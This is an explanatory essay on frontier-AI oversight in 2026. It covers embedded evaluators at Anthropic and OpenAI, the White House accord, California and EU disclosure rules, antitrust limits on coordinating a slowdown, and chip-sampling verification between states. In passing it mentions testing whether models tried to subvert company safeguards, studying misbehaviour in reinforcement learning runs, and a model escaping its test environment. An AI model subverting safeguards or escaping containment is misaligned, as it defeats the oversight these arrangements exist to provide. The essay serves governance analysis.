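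METR used evidence it couldn't fully publish to study how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

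Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but little about how. This is close to what a designer of such a system would want, although outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The result would have helped a rival judge whether Anthropic was holding back.

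OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sam Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of employee-level access. METR, for example, will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, within agreed limits.

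Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test specific claims, such as the claim that models have not tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

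If verdicts on such claims were published, competitors would learn how carefully OpenAI works without learning how capable its models are. Anthropic could use that information, since some duties in its policy apply only when competitors have demonstrated their own precautions.

The main weakness of these arrangements is that the companies control them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment, but it noted that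 its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

Gyges is right that the comparison with banks is weak, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access if a finding became too embarrassing. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

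An evaluator that works in several companies is also an attractive target for spies. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, but believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

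### Telling a regulator and telling the public

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. The accord commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an independent evaluator, and appoints an independent board committee to receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

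None of the four layers requires a company to send its results to a regulator, the public or another company. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* and noted that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

California law already requires AI developers to disclose some information publicly and some only to officials. Under SB 53, passed in 2025, large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from California's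 public records law, so rivals don't see them, and they need not include the scores that rivals would most want.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. That threshold may exclude some very capable models, since training most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer calculations.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also sends most details to officials. Companies that sign it give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report when they put one of the most capable models on the market. They have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The code covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, but because the report is tied to a market launch, it may reveal little about a model that stays in-house. It is legally unclear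 whether the underlying AI Act covers such a model.

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, which could not remove them. Amodei has proposed that federal law include embedded evaluators too, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI progress.

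A duty to tell a regulator doesn't inform rivals directly, but rivals may learn from the regulator's actions. If the regulator blocked a release, every competitor would know that it considered the AI system dangerous, and competitors might speed up in response, as they do in Ding's model.

### What competition law allows

Companies could also share their progress with each other privately, but American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could break this law because customers would wait longer for better products. Even without an explicit agreement, competitors who exchange confidential plans may find it easier to avoid competing. Although a score for an unreleased model isn't a price, a rival can learn from it what its competitor may soon be selling.

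Publishing a score is usually legally safer than sharing it privately with a rival, since customers can also use the information and each company decides alone. But public statements can still lead to lawsuits. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of "publicly agreeing" to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

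AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also consider the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable because a joint slowdown would protect today's leading companies even if it didn't make anyone safer.

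The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most of what they want to share. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For instance, sharing a method for detecting misbehaving models is much easier to defend than agreeing on when to train the next model.

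Old guidance from the antitrust agencies shows how an intermediary can help competitors share data. Under a 1996 policy written for health care, which lawyers also applied to other industries, the agencies normally did not challenge an exchange of price or cost data if a third party collected the data and it was more than three months old. At least five competitors also had to contribute, and none could supply more than a quarter of any published figure.

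The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, partly out of concern that modern software could extract useful information even from old, pooled data. Frontier AI companies would have struggled to meet its conditions anyway. METR's first risk report, for example, included only four companies and came out about two months after the period it covered.

An intermediary could still collect each company's scores and tell the companies only what they need to know, such as whether they all kept to a promised delay. It would have to be careful about what it shared, because courts can treat an intermediary that coordinates competitors as part of an illegal agreement.

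Cryptography could replace the intermediary for some purposes. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out who was richer without revealing how much money they had. Two AI companies could compare scores in the same way, but Yao's method doesn't stop either of them from entering a false number. The comparison would also tell two close rivals which of them was ahead, which is dangerous in some race models.

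### Checking computing use between states

Governments that don't trust each other's evaluators might still be able to check what each other's chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit described a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The chip's owner would keep records of every training run, and inspectors would later ask for the records that matched a fingerprint and repeat parts of the training to check them. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

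Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a state secretly uses a share f of its declared chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance that they miss the run is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 1%, checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that took part, whether the state has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. If f is only 0.1%, checking 300 chips gives about a 26% chance, and inspectors need to check about 3,000 to reach 95%. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely discovery was enough to deter cheating, so fairly light inspections might work if they happened often enough.

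The calculation covers only declared chips. A state could train a model on smuggled chips, which random sampling of the register would not find. It could also disguise training as ordinary business, because reinforcement learning involves generating huge numbers of answers, much as serving customers does. Better training methods would weaken the checks further by letting a state do more with fewer chips.

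These checks mainly suit people who want rivals to agree on restraint. A rival learns how large the other side's training runs are, but not how capable the resulting models will be, so the checks reveal less about who is ahead than a published score does. But repeating part of a training run could expose the developer's methods and perhaps the model itself. The same conflict between transparency and security has prevented many arms control agreements. Inspectors might reduce it by working in a sealed facility that both sides had examined and reporting only their verdict.

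States have started with a much simpler measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up with China in September 2026. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, without requiring either side to disclose its best scores. But an honest call about a model that had escaped from its test environment would also reveal something about the model's capabilities.
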